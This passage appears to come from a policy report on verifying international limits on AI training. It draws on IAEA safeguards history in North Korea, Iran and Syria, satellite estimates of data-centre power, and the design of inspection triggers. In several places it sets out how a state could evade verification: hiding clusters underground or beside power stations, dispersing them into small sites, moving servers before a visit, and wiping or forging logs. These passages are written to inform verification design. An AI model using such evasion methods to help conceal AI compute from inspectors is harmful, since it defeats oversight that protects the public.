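Only part of this result comes from the image, which can show the number of fans but not the type of chip. The researchers usually infer the chip type from the owner's known purchases. They can also misread the equipment. When they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

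Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If that applied to Abilene, the site could have anywhere from about 280,000 to 550,000 chips, although the real error is probably smaller because the estimate draws on six sources. Even the low figure is well above the 156,000 Blackwell chips needed to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, so the estimate is good enough to show that the site could do such a run. It is too rough for a chip inventory, because the range is 270,000 chips wide and a state could hide a cluster big enough for a run of that size within it.

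The current dataset has 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The largest is Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the dataset covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. It compared the sites with chip sales to get this estimate, because no one can tell from the images alone how many sites are missing.

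Most of the sites are in the United States, where companies publicise their projects and local governments often put permits online. Epoch AI says its view of a site's future is much less clear without such documents. Its estimates may therefore be less accurate in China than in Texas, but a verification agency would need accuracy just as much in both places.

### What a state could hide

Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training AI models or answering users' questions, and they are weak evidence of who is using the chips. Companies rent computing from one another, and Epoch AI often cannot establish what share of a site each customer has. AI computing is also hard to distinguish from other computing, especially at smaller sites with modest cooling.

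Putting the chips underground hides the hall, but the heat may still be detectable. A cluster of 39,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, continuously gives off about 55 megawatts of heat, far more than a centrifuge plant. Outdoor cooling towers for that much heat would be visible. But if the operator discharged the heat into a river with a flow of 100 cubic metres a second, the water would warm by only about 0.13 °C once mixed, hard to distinguish from natural variation. A large coal power station gives off more than a gigawatt of waste heat, so a cluster next to it could share its cooling water without adding much to the heat discharged.

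Scher and Thiergart, writing in November 2024, were more worried about dispersal. They argued that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 H100s, which need about 6 megawatts per cluster. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI. The run of 10²⁶ operations would take eight of these 5,000-chip clusters, or ten if spreading the work wasted a fifth of the computation. Energy efficiency was improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so two years later the same calculations would need little more than 2 megawatts per site.

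Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, were also sceptical about large sites. They argued in late 2024 that chip numbers, chip types and power use were difficult to determine from images. Epoch AI has since shown that power use, at least, can be estimated usefully for large data centres, as can chip numbers when sales records are available.

These studies do not answer Scher and Thiergart's point about small data centres. The Federation of American Scientists mainly studied sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. Neither tried to find a 6-megawatt cluster that a government was trying to hide. Scher and Thiergart's judgement therefore still stands for dispersed clusters. They did not reject imagery altogether, since they recommended monitoring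 data-centre construction as well as chips.

Searching a whole country for small sites would also be expensive. One set of images of China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million even at $15 per square kilometre, and the cheapest images might not show the fans. It makes more sense to first get a list of places from other records. If an electricity company supplied the addresses of 400 customers using more than 5 megawatts, analysts could buy sharp images of all of them for a small fraction of that. They could set aside the obvious steelworks and cement plants, unless the power use looked too high for the visible machinery, but someone would still have to go inside the remaining buildings.

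## How undeclared nuclear programmes were found, and what inspectors could do next

A scientific paper, a customs record or a satellite image can give the IAEA a reason to ask about a building, but its inspectors usually have to enter to learn what happens inside. The agency's agreements set out the steps it may take between the first doubt and a report to the UN Security Council. The agency went through most of these steps in North Korea, Iran and Syria, with very different results.

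### From a question to the Security Council

Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. It explains how IAEA staff grade their findings. A mismatch between a plant's records and an inspector's observations is a discrepancy. If it involves a significant quantity of material, staff classify it as a possible anomaly and report it to the Director General. A satellite image of a possible unreported nuclear facility or a refusal to let inspectors in is also an anomaly.

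The agency can then take these steps:

1. It asks the state for clarification, often showing it the information behind the question.
2. It requests complementary access, if the state has an Additional Protocol. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting.
3. Its inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. Laboratories search the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, whose isotopes can show whether somebody enriched or irradiated the material.
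4. It requests a special inspection. This right comes from the comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the state need not have an Additional Protocol.
5. The Director General reports to the Board of Governors, which can find the state in non-compliance.
6. The Board refers the case to the Security Council.

Complementary access under the protocol gives inspectors limited rights at a place the state has never declared. They can take environmental samples, but they can look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the question. If the state cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

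Heinonen counts only two attempts at special inspections. Romania's new government asked for one in May 1992 to examine plutonium experiments carried out under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and the IAEA reported the results that September. North Korea refused the other. A request for a special inspection comes close to a public accusation, whereas complementary access is a routine part of the protocol.

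The Board also has some choice about when to refer a case to the Security Council. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but under the standard safeguards agreement it "may" report a case when the agency cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use. The Board can suspend a state's technical assistance. The General Conference, in which all member states vote, can suspend a state's membership rights on the Board's recommendation. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions.

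### North Korea, 1992–93

The United States had monitored the nuclear complex at Yongbyon by satellite since the 1980s, so the site was already under suspicion when inspectors first arrived in 1992. That May, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

The IAEA found the mistake in this account through its own laboratory work. Reprocessing removes americium from plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, then decays into new americium, about 5% of it in the first year and about 14% within three years. The proportion of americium in a speck of plutonium therefore shows when it was last purified. Dust from a single operation should all be the same age, but the samples from Yongbyon pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The IAEA also found that the declared plutonium did not match the waste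 solutions, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it admitted.

Inspectors wanted to visit two sites that seemed to hold the missing waste, which would have shown how much plutonium the operators had extracted. North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection, and American officials showed the Board satellite photographs of the sites. North Korea refused again, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

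That took eleven months from the first declaration. The Board could act so quickly partly because North Korea had committed a clear breach by shutting inspectors out, so the Board did not have to settle the dispute over how much plutonium was missing. According to the IAEA's text of the decision, the Board also considered the agency's inability to verify that no material had been diverted.

Even after the referral, inspectors never established whether North Korea's first declaration was complete. The country announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the decision. In May 1994 its operators unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed the evidence of the reactor's history. Inspectors remained at Yongbyon until December 2002 to monitor a freeze agreed with the United States. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

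### Iran from 2002

In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Outsiders have long suspected that a foreign intelligence service gave the group its information. That December the Institute for Science and International Security published commercial satellite images of both sites, and in February 2003 ElBaradei visited Natanz and saw a centrifuge plant under construction.

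Failing to declare an unfinished plant was not necessarily a breach, because Iran then followed an older rule under which a state normally had to submit a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran's clearer violations were smaller and older. It had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without reporting it, and had used some of it to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran.

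Iran did not let inspectors take samples at Kalaye Electric until August 2003, by which time it had rebuilt part of the premises. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted the tests. The agency took about two years to establish that many of the highly enriched particles had probably come from Pakistan on second-hand centrifuge parts. Environmental samples are excellent evidence that material was present, but they do not show who enriched it.

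The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, three years after the exiles' announcement, and referred it to the Security Council the following February. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* notes that the Board used separate resolutions for the two steps. Iran had been applying its Additional Protocol voluntarily since December 2003, but in response to the referral it stopped that same month.

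A later investigation began after Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018 and Israel shared the material with the IAEA. The agency's evaluations raised questions about four undeclared places. Inspectors used complementary access at three of them in 2019 and 2020, and the IAEA (2025) reports that they found processed uranium particles at all three. At the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had cleared the ground so thoroughly that there was little point in sampling.

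In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment, which the agency delivered on 31 May 2025. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes the main conclusion, that three of the places belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s. According to an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), the agency also concluded that Iran had kept material or equipment from the programme at the fourth place, Turquzabad, from 2009 to 2018.

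Six years after their first visit, the inspectors had confirmed the main facts of a programme that had ended two decades earlier. They could do this because uranium particles survive for decades and are difficult to clean up.

### Syria from 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building near the Euphrates in Syria's eastern province of Deir al-Zor. Israeli intelligence had identified it as a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008. Commercial satellites had photographed the building as early as 2003, but it looked like a plain square box, and nobody outside the intelligence services had a reason to examine it.

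Inspectors visited once, in June 2008. Syria had removed the wreckage and put up a new building, but samples they took contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs. The agency thought this unlikely, because munitions usually contain depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. It also asked about Syria's purchases of graphite, pumps and barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria said the graphite was for the steel industry and the pumps for water supplies.

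The government then refused further visits to the site and to three other places the agency thought were connected with it. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor, and in June the Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed action, and the Council took none.

Finding the rest took another fifteen years. In 2024 Syria allowed sampling at the three connected sites, and the Arms Control Association (2025) reports that one of them had many particles of processed uranium, some of a kind produced when a plant converts ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December. On 17 July 2026 the new authorities told the IAEA about a hidden store, and inspectors visited it in August. In *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, Murphy (2026) reports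 that the agency confirmed the bombed building was a reactor under construction and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods.

American and Israeli intelligence had again been ahead of the inspectors. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that both countries had been closely watching a site where, Israeli officials said, the old regime kept nuclear material. Inspectors also saw a large stock of graphite, which suggests they were right to ask about Syria's purchases 18 years before. In September the Board ended its 2011 finding on Syria by consensus, according to AFP (2026).

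### Which source came first

Heinonen's study lists eight states whose non-compliance came to the Board's attention. Iran appears twice in the table because the 2018 documents opened a new investigation.

| Case | What came first | What the IAEA's own work added |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Defeat in war, which gave inspectors wide rights | The scale of the hidden programme |
| Romania, 1992 | A new government's request | Confirmation of past plutonium experiments |
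| North Korea, 1992 | Foreign satellite images of the complex | Proof of undeclared plutonium |
| Iran, 2002 | An exile group's announcement | Enriched particles and an unreported import |
| Libya, 2003 | Foreign intelligence, then Libya's own announcement | Details of the suppliers |
| South Korea, 2004 | The government's declaration on enrichment | Earlier samples that pointed to plutonium work |
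| Egypt, 2004–05 | Papers by Egyptian scientists | An inventory of unreported material |
| Syria, 2007–08 | Israeli intelligence | Uranium particles, and later the fuel |
| Iran, 2018 | Documents that Israeli agents took | Uranium particles at three sites |

Published documents gave the first sign in one of the nine cases, which involved small experiments that the scientists had not tried to hide. Trade data gave the first sign in none. The exiles' announcement was public, but it rested on secret information. Open sources alone have therefore never exposed a large programme that a government was hiding. Heinonen similarly writes that finding clandestine facilities usually requires intelligence capabilities, which the IAEA does not have.

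The count slightly understates the value of open sources. Most of these cases began before 2009, when analysts had fewer images and much weaker software. Analysts also resolve many small inconsistencies by letter, and those never become public cases. Nor can the count include governments that decided against building a plant because they expected somebody to notice. Even so, the record does not support relying on published sources and customs statistics as the main way to discover a hidden programme. They usually helped after a tip, when analysts used them to find the right building or test the government's explanation.

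The IAEA's own samples have a much better record. They showed that North Korea's declaration was false, undermined Iran's account of Kalaye Electric and contradicted Syria's story about the bombs, but inspectors had to know where to sample.

### How good the detection record is

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed nuclear non-proliferation treaties, American–Soviet and American–Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans. For each kind of agreement, he found no known major failure of the strongest widely used verification system. For non-proliferation, that system is a comprehensive safeguards agreement together with an Additional Protocol. Comprehensive agreements alone repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, especially before the 1990s reforms, but in every case the programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced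 a weapon.

This is encouraging, but the clean record rests on very few tests. Baker writes that the strongest systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation and detected them all. If there were three attempts, a system that catches only 37% of violators would still catch all three about one time in 20 (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Attempts also usually become known because they were detected, so the sample tends to leave out any that succeeded. The best counterargument is that secrets also come out through wars, defectors and changes of government, as in Iraq and Syria, and none of these has yet revealed a large programme that the stronger system missed.

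Heinonen adds that none of the eight states had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. South Korea had none in force during its experiments, but its protocol took effect months before it disclosed them. The pattern could mean that the protocol works, or that governments with something to hide avoid it. South Korea's case is some evidence that it works, because the government disclosed its experiments when it expected inspectors to gain access.

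Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, and the failure in Iraq gave governments a reason to strengthen safeguards. Baker's main lesson for AI is therefore to create a limited verification system early, with legal powers that governments can extend quickly when they want to. He also wants engineers to develop ways to check AI chips without exposing the owner's code and data. He argues that, with this preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed.

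### Information without access: Iran since June 2025

Events in Iran have tested what the agency can do with very good information and almost no access. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, based on the comprehensive assessment. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, before inspectors could visit the newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

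The IAEA knew this stock of highly enriched uranium better than almost any other. According to its June 2026 report, inspectors had themselves verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, or 98% of that material. The one-month deadline for detecting a loss of such material passed in July 2025.

Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. Diplomacy then seemed likely to restore access when Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on the subject. The agency's first inspection after the attacks of February 2026 was in June, at the Bushehr power station. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was also the only place the agency inspected in the quarter before November.

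Iran says the attacks make normal safeguards impossible, and the danger to inspectors was real. The four Western governments that pressed for a referral answer that no current technical or safety reason prevents a visit. They explain in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the Board had postponed the referral for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely, because Russia and China, which hold vetoes, voted against the referral.

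In November the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, and it could not answer the questions raised by its satellite images without a visit. It had also lost continuity of knowledge, its term for the unbroken record that links one measurement of the material to the next. If inspectors eventually find 400 kg, they will have to work out whether the other 41 kg was destroyed in the bombing, buried or taken away.

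A similar interruption would do more damage to the verification of AI development. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of nearly five during 17 months without inspections. A cluster of 40,000 chips could then train a model that would have taken about 190,000 chips at the last count, even if the state had bought no more chips.

### Inside a suspected data centre

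Suppose that, under an AI agreement, analysts suspect that a building with a 55-megawatt power supply holds the 39,000 H100 chips from the earlier example. The government says the building is a bank's data centre. What could inspectors establish if they entered with 24 hours' notice?

Inspectors could probably find out whether the chips were there. Housing 39,000 chips takes nearly 4,900 eight-chip servers, which at about 130 kg each weigh more than 600 tonnes in total. If two workers can remove and load a server in ten minutes, 34 pairs working without a break could empty the building in a day. With only two hours' notice, the operator would need about 400 pairs. The workers would leave behind cooling equipment and power lines far too large for a bank, and a satellite might photograph the lorries.

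An AI model is far easier to remove than nuclear equipment. A one-terabyte file takes 80 seconds to copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, and an operator can wipe the disks and logs within hours. Uranium dust stayed in the rebuilt workshop in Tehran, but a training run leaves no such residue. Data-centre inspectors would therefore have no equivalent of environmental sampling, the technique that did most to confirm the nuclear cases.

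| Evidence | What it could show | How the operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and serial numbers | An undeclared cluster, and perhaps who sold the chips | Moving the servers before the visit |
| Network cables and switches | Whether all the chips can work on one job | Rewiring, which takes days in a large hall |
| The electricity company's meter records | The most computing the site could have done | Generating power on site |
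| Job logs and stored models | What the chips were computing | Deleting or forging them |
| Interviews with staff | Purpose, customers and dates | Coached or frightened witnesses |

The meter records are useful partly because another organisation holds them. Running the whole cluster for 90 days takes about 119 gigawatt-hours. If the records show only 20 gigawatt-hours, the site could have performed at most about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the same efficiency, so a run of 10²⁶ operations did not happen there. If they show 119, inspectors still would not know whether the chips had trained a model or served customers. Customer demand usually falls at night, while a training run continues at full power, but an operator could fill the quiet hours with other work.

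Inspectors could therefore detect undeclared capacity much more reliably than an undeclared training run, which is another reason to treat failure to declare a large cluster as a breach in itself. They would have far more trouble detecting a forbidden run that the state had carried out on a declared cluster.

Baker and colleagues propose ways to check what chips do at known sites. Devices that both sides have examined could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the declared work on a separate, secure cluster and compare the results. Some of this equipment could be fitted to existing chips, so an agency might install it after finding an undeclared cluster, but it would record only what happened after it was installed. Baker and colleagues also expect that the technical methods could be circumvented until substantial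 further research is done.

### Who could make inspectors' visits happen

No international body can demand entry to a data centre today. American export officials check chips abroad, normally with the host government's consent, and Nvidia can ask to inspect a customer's equipment. These checks cover only hardware from the United States or Nvidia. The European Commission's powers cover only models on the EU market.

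An AI agreement could let either an agency's own staff or other member states request a visit. Under the Additional Protocol, the agency's staff can do so without a Board vote or an accusation from another state. Baker (2023) notes that inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often under the protocol because it is politically much easier. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

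*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, was published in June 2026 by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University and draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. It finds that challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power protects the suspected state. The paper proposes a new agency that would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with voluntary reports from operators. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger the right to a challenge inspection, without anyone having to make an accusation.

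The main weakness is that most of these data would come from the state under suspicion, or from companies it controls. A government that generates its own power and buys smuggled chips might never set off the trigger, just as Iraq's secret sites never appeared in its nuclear accounts. The data would be more useful for checking honest or careless operators and clusters that depend on foreign suppliers.

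False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose the agency reviews 2,000 large electricity users every month and its software wrongly flags 0.5% of them. It would get 10 false alarms a month, or 120 a year, and perhaps one alarm from a real hidden cluster. If every alarm led straight to a challenge inspection, governments would soon object, but if the agency raised the threshold, it might miss the cluster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave setting the triggers to later work. A sensible compromise would be to send an automatic request for clarification after each alarm, allow a few days for a reply, and have the agency's staff choose which answers to check on site.

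For clusters that no data feed covers, Baker and colleagues propose relying more on people, through whistleblower protections and rewards, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Open sources and satellite images would supplement these methods. This ranking fits the nuclear record, in which insiders and spies were often the first to reveal undeclared programmes.

The main weakness of the whistleblower programme, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 200 people know, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 50 people it falls to 22%. If the 200 are ten times less likely to talk, because the government has chosen them carefully or threatened their families, the chance is about 10%. These figures assume that people decide independently,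 which they may not. The drawback of intelligence is that the accused state can dismiss it as a rival's invention, and other members cannot easily check it.

The state can refuse a visit no matter who requests it. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a presumed violation, or defining it as a breach of procedure, which is roughly what the Board did with North Korea. The agreement would also need much shorter deadlines, because even the North Korean case took eleven months, which is long enough for three 90-day training runs and the release of the finished models.

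A referral to the Security Council would achieve little against the United States or China, the countries that matter most, because each could veto any action. If one of them broke its limits or refused an inspection, the other would probably suspend its own limits. It would need the inspectors' evidence, or a clear record of the refusal, while the training run was still going on.

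## Who judges the information, and the dispute over the state-level concept

At the IAEA, a small team for each state draws a conclusion from the state's accounts, inspection results, satellite images and tips from other governments, and senior staff review it. Between 2012 and 2014, Russia and several other governments criticised this arrangement as opaque, unfair and open to manipulation by rival intelligence services. China or the United States could raise the same objections to a body that judged their AI programmes.

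### One team for each state

The safeguards department has a state evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement. A country officer leads the group, and the other members know the state's nuclear industry and how inspectors verify it. The group continually compares everything the agency knows about the state, a process called state evaluation. Some of the comparisons are simple. For example, certain radiotherapy machines have shields of depleted uranium, and the agency keeps a directory of the world's radiotherapy centres. Staff compare this directory with the depleted uranium that states have reported, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). A state that has reported none but owns three such machines can expect a letter asking why, and the explanation will probably be an oversight.

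The group also plans the inspections. It works out the state's possible routes to weapons material, sets technical objectives, and writes a state-level approach, an internal document listing the measures that could meet each objective. An annual plan then schedules these measures. In *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the IAEA gives the example of a state whose only nuclear facility is a reactor. One objective there is to detect hidden work on reprocessing. Inspectors could make short-notice visits and take samples at research institutes, while analysts at headquarters study the state's published research. If one measure proves impractical, the group can rely more on the others.

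Planning for the state as a whole in this way is the state-level concept. Under the old checklists for each type of facility, two identical reactors in different countries received much the same inspections, whatever else each country had. Now the inspections can differ, and the IAEA says that only six state-specific factors may influence them:

1. The type of safeguards agreement, and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state.
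2. The state's nuclear industry and related technical abilities.
3. The technical abilities of the national or regional authority that keeps the nuclear accounts, such as whether it has its own measuring equipment.
4. Whether the agency can use particular measures there, such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections.
5. Cooperation, which includes punctual reports, visas for inspectors, access to sites and replies to questions.
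6. The agency's experience in the state, including unresolved anomalies, power cuts that affect its cameras and fighting that keeps inspectors away.

### What the broader conclusion asserts

Each group records its findings in a state evaluation report. The director of its division must approve the report, and a departmental committee then recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports the conclusions for all states to the Board once a year. These reviews make it unlikely that one analyst's prejudice will become an official finding, although every reviewer works for the same organisation.

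The IAEA draws the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities, only if it has found no sign of diversion or undeclared work, has done enough work to justify the conclusion, and has dealt with every anomaly and open question. A first broader conclusion has usually taken four to ten years. The agency drew the conclusion for 75 states for 2025, according to an EU statement (2026), and was still evaluating 63 others that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. It also drew the conclusion for 75 states for 2024, including Morocco for the first time.

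A state can fail to receive the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. The EU noted that the agency could not draw it for Ukraine for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material, though they had found nothing of concern there. Mayhew describes how Libya lost its broader conclusion for 2019, when inspectors could not reach every location during its civil war. For several Iranian facilities, the agency could not draw even the narrower conclusion that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. It also has difficulty with some states that have very little nuclear material and still use an old form of agreement. The IAEA points out that this form suspends their duty to submit a first inventory and the agency's right to check it.

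The broader conclusion also doesn't prove that a state is hiding nothing. The IAEA offers "credible assurance" because absolute assurance is impossible, and that assurance can be much weaker for a group of states than for each state in it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of states in this group had a hidden programme and that the agency's search would find 70% of such programmes. After a clean result, the chance that a particular state has one falls from 2% to about 0.6%, but the chance that at least one of 75 such states has one is still more than a third.

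Integrated safeguards are the lighter inspection programme that a finding called the broader conclusion permits. Most declared material is of little use for a weapon until somebody enriches or reprocesses it, so if the agency is confident that the state has no hidden plant to do this, it can check the declared material less often. The annual plan covers every technical objective on every plausible route for a state without the broader conclusion, but only a selection of those objectives for a state with it.

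The savings from integrated safeguards are large. In 2014 the 53 states under integrated safeguards held 75% of all safeguarded material and used about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states with only a comprehensive agreement held 2% of the material and used more than 20% of the budget, or about 15 times as much per unit of material. Iran was one of the 55 and probably accounted for much of that spending. But if the agency draws the broader conclusion about a state by mistake, it overlooks a hidden plant and also relaxes the checks on the material that could supply it.

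### How the quarrel began

The agency produced its first state evaluation report in 1995 and began using state-level approaches in 2001, years before the practice became controversial in 2012. Mayhew, who interviewed former officials and diplomats, thinks several events combined to cause the controversy. In November 2010 Herman Nackaerts, then head of the safeguards department, told a symposium that the agency needed to develop its approach further, and some governments took this for a new policy. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance, based largely, in Mayhew's account, on American intelligence. The annual safeguards report to the Board in June 2012 then described the evaluation groups and state-specific factors in more practical detail than before, and several states objected.

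At the General Conference that September, Russian delegates accused the Secretariat, the agency's staff under the Director General, of applying the conference's resolutions selectively and deciding matters "behind closed doors". The conference asked for a report. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, delivered an eleven-page report in August 2013, and the Board received it very badly. Some diplomats said they had never seen terms that the agency had been using for years. According to people who were there, two senior officials contradicted each other on whether integrated safeguards and the state-level concept were the same thing.

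The Secretariat then invited written questions from every member state and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. Its second document, issued in August, was about 60 pages long, and even some of the more vocal critics received it well.

### The objections and the replies

Mayhew records that in 2012 several states complained that the term "safeguards-relevant information" was too unclear and could let politics into the process. In a 2014 document, the Secretariat responded mainly by defining the term and giving figures. Information counted only if it was relevant to safeguards and helped staff reach a sound conclusion. Each year the agency received around 700,000 entries in states' accounting reports and 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols, but only about 150 reports of refused procurement enquiries. Staff with technical expertise checked each item before anyone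 used it.

States supply most of the information by count, but a count doesn't measure how much each item matters. An accounting entry usually confirms what the agency expected, while one tip about a building in the desert can start a fifteen-year investigation. The Secretariat's description of its internal reviews was more convincing, although no outsider could observe them. In October 2014, two months after the document appeared, Grigory Berdennikov, the Russian governor on the Board, still complained that the IAEA seemed to expect states to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information".

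The second objection concerned intelligence from a state's rivals. The 2014 document said that the agency analysed every item before acting on it, and that its first step was always to approach the state concerned. It also said that the agency had found some third-party information credible and some not. Berdennikov was not reassured, and warned in the same speech that the Secretariat could become a supranational body for collecting and analysing intelligence. Mayhew considers such fears unfounded. He points out that an allegation is useful only if it names a location inspectors can visit, and recalls that the agency rejected the forged Niger letters in 2003, when the United States was using false information about Iraq to justify an invasion.

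That is good evidence that the staff could resist a powerful member. It also shows the limits of an honest evaluator, since the invasion began less than two weeks later. The letters were also crude, and a state accused on better evidence may not be able to examine it. In 2008 the agency reported that it had much of its material on Iran's alleged weapons studies only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies.

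Checking information protects a state against false tips but not against selective ones. Suppose two states each have ten undeclared facilities, and the agency finds two in each by its own efforts. A foreign intelligence service then reports four more in the state it dislikes, and inspectors confirm all four. All the findings are correct, but the record now shows six violations in that state and two in the other, though both have ten. Berdennikov complained about the Secretariat's choice of information, but the suppliers of that information have already chosen what to pass on.

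Several governments also expected unequal treatment. Some thought judging the national accounting authority would count against developing countries, and one state close to integrated safeguards worried that a weak authority could deprive it of the broader conclusion. Others thought cooperation was hard to quantify, which left room for subjective judgements. In the 2013 report, the IAEA promised that it would not use the factors "to rate or grade States" or include political considerations. In 2014 it explained cooperation in terms that staff can check against dates, such as when a report arrived or how quickly a government issued a visa. Mayhew finds this convincing. He also quotes Jill Cooley, a safeguards specialist, who points out that poor cooperation does not change a state's possible routes to a weapon, so the inspections' objectives stay the same.

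The reply about experience was weaker, since staff have to judge how much an unresolved anomaly matters. But the old checklist was not neutral either, because it sent inspectors wherever there were declared facilities. A state with a large civil industry had many inspections, while a state whose only plant was secret had hardly any.

Some states also suspected that the agency wanted to use Additional Protocol powers in countries that had not accepted a protocol. The General Conference addressed this in its 2013 resolution, where it stressed that safeguards must not discriminate and distinguished legal duties from voluntary measures. In 2014 it recorded that the state-level concept "does not, and will not, entail the introduction of any additional rights or obligations". In 2015 it called on the agency to keep strictly to existing agreements and to consult each state on its approach. These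 assurances limit what inspectors may demand, but they do not let a government see how the agency's staff reached a judgement about it.

### What remained in dispute

The project behind NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020) brought together Russian, American and other experts, whose disagreements often did not follow national lines. Berdennikov himself signed a set of principles with an American, an Australian and another Russian. The four accepted state-level approaches and the evaluation of all relevant information, provided that the IAEA used only objective factors and based its conclusions on its own work. This suggests that Russia objected less to the method than to who controlled it and who could check it.

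The four also wanted the Secretariat to describe to the Board the information behind its conclusions and defend it in open discussion. That would answer the charge of secrecy, but governments might then share less intelligence. Other participants suggested a standard procedure for receiving such information and an independent safeguards auditor. The better compromise seems to be the auditor, who could see the files without publishing them.

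Bytchkov and Cooley list several unsettled issues in *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper from the same project. The ranking of routes depends on each group's opinion of what a state could build and how fast. No one had independently assessed whether state-level approaches worked. Neither outside experts nor the state concerned can see the full approaches, although the agency discusses parts of them with the state. The annual report contains too little detail for members to judge whether the conclusions are sound. The agency had also lacked performance targets, which its Pathfinder software now includes. The secrecy remains, and in June 2026 even the EU, which supports the state-level concept, said it looked forward to more information.

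### Fair differences between states under an AI agreement

An AI agency would also have to decide where to send its inspectors. Counterparts of the six factors are easy to find, but some would be much easier to apply fairly than others.

| IAEA factor | Possible AI counterpart | How objective it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and last conclusion | Which checks the state has accepted | Anyone can look it up |
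| Nuclear industry and abilities | Accelerators, chip factories, skilled developers | Good for chips, poor for skill |
| National accounting authority | Error rate in the chip register, from sample counts | Good, but rich states would find it easier to do well |
| Measures the agency can use | Whether monitoring devices work in the data centres | Good |
| Cooperation | Days taken to answer questions and admit inspectors | Good, if the agency asks everyone similar questions |
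| Past experience | Unresolved questions, missed visits | Doubtful |

The last two rows could introduce political bias indirectly. Suppose two governments each answer 90% of questions on time. The agency asks one of them 10 questions and the other 60, because a rival keeps sending tips about the second. The first then has one late answer and the second has six. If the agency bases inspections on the number of late answers, the second state gets more inspections, which produce more questions. Using the rate instead removes this effect, because both states have a rate of 10%.

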